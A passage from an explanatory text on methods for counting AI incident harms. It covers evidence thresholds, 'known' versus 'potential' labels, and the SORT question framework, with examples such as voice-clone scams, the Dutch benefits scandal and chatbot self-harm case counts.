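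Evidence thresholds are the usual remedy. The distinct-fact rule, adapted from criminal law, already requires each label to rest on a fact that no other label relies on. A threshold also requires someone to have observed that fact. For trust, the threshold might be a measured change in behaviour, such as fewer answered calls. Suppose the tax office and the emergency line have such figures but the pension office and the clinic do not. The trust label would then apply to two incidents instead of four, and money would be the most common label even under a full count.

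Thresholds favour harms that leave records. Banks log every transfer, but few offices measure whether the public still believes them. Applying one strict rule to every category would barely change the total for money but halve the total for trust, which could make a poorly measured harm look rare. Coders can address this by defining the evidence separately for each category and marking weaker cases as "potential", as GMF annotators do with causes. In this example, the database would list trust as "known" in two incidents and "potential" in two more. Readers would then see a range of two to four incidents instead of a single figure that depended on how cautious the coder was.

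The same approach would help with the Dutch case. The cabinet's resignation is strong evidence that ministers accepted political responsibility, but weaker evidence that parents stopped relying on the benefits office. A fall in claims from eligible parents would be better evidence of that. Without that figure, a coder could record the loss of trust as potential and the repayments as known.

### Defining the question before counting

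All of these methods start with a fixed list of categories and produce one set of totals for every reader. Mengesha and colleagues instead begin with the reader's question. Their SORT method has four parts:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes the subject to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period

The finished question has the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" This form is modeled on PICO, a template medical researchers use to specify the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome in a clinical question.

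For the tax-office case, one question might be how many of the taxpayers who received a call in a cloned official's voice gave away account data each year. Another might be how many of the taxpayers who heard about such calls ignored a genuine call each year. The same campaign contributes to both answers, and nobody has to choose its primary harm. The answers cover different events in different groups of people, so there is no reason to add them together or expect them to sum to the number of incidents.

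The question also determines the unit of count. For Grok, an analyst could ask how many of the images it posted between 29 December and 9 January sexualised children, and the published estimate is 23,000. An analyst could also ask how many women whose photographs were on X became targets in the same period, but would find no estimate. In the Dutch case, the model selected 26,000 childcare claims, and staff then cut or stopped 60 to 70% of them, or roughly 15,600 to 18,200. How many of those decisions were wrong is a separate question, and the benefits office has not re-examined them.

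Mengesha and colleagues have a rule for such gaps. Analysts first look for an authoritative source that measures the harm directly. If there is none, they combine partial sources, and if those are also missing, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the highest plausible figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, or the experts cannot agree, the analysts abstain from giving an estimate. An incident database would normally still show a number in that situation, which would be its count of recorded entries.

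Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows how much a precise question can change a count. They found eight matching US entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, so most of the apparent increase was in coverage.

The method then compares the trend in harm with the trend in exposure. In the self-harm study, estimated use grew faster than estimated harm, so the most likely category was "mitigating", meaning more exposure but less harm per use. The researchers also simulated the result many times using rough margins of error. "Mitigating" came out in 58.6% of the runs and "escalating" in 9.8%. In the other 31.6%, the trends were too weak to classify. These percentages depend on margins that the researchers chose by judgement, but unlike a ranking of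 categories, they show how uncertain the result is.

SORT works less well for deliberate harm. Fraudsters do not report how many people they called, and failed attempts rarely reach the news, so the researchers could not classify the trend in deepfake scams. The method also compares whole periods, so comparing 2025 with 2026 could hide both the surge in Grok's images and the later restrictions, because they would fall partly within the same year. For sexual deepfakes in general, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and platform data, because the problem is now too common to measure with incident reports.

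A precise question can also be too narrow. If analysts ask only about teenagers who died after talking to a chatbot, they will find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. The researchers treat a high proportion of partial matches as a sign that the question is too narrow.

The method works less well for an overview, because it does not rank money against trust and each new question requires another search and another set of estimates. Each search still depends on which harms coders recorded.
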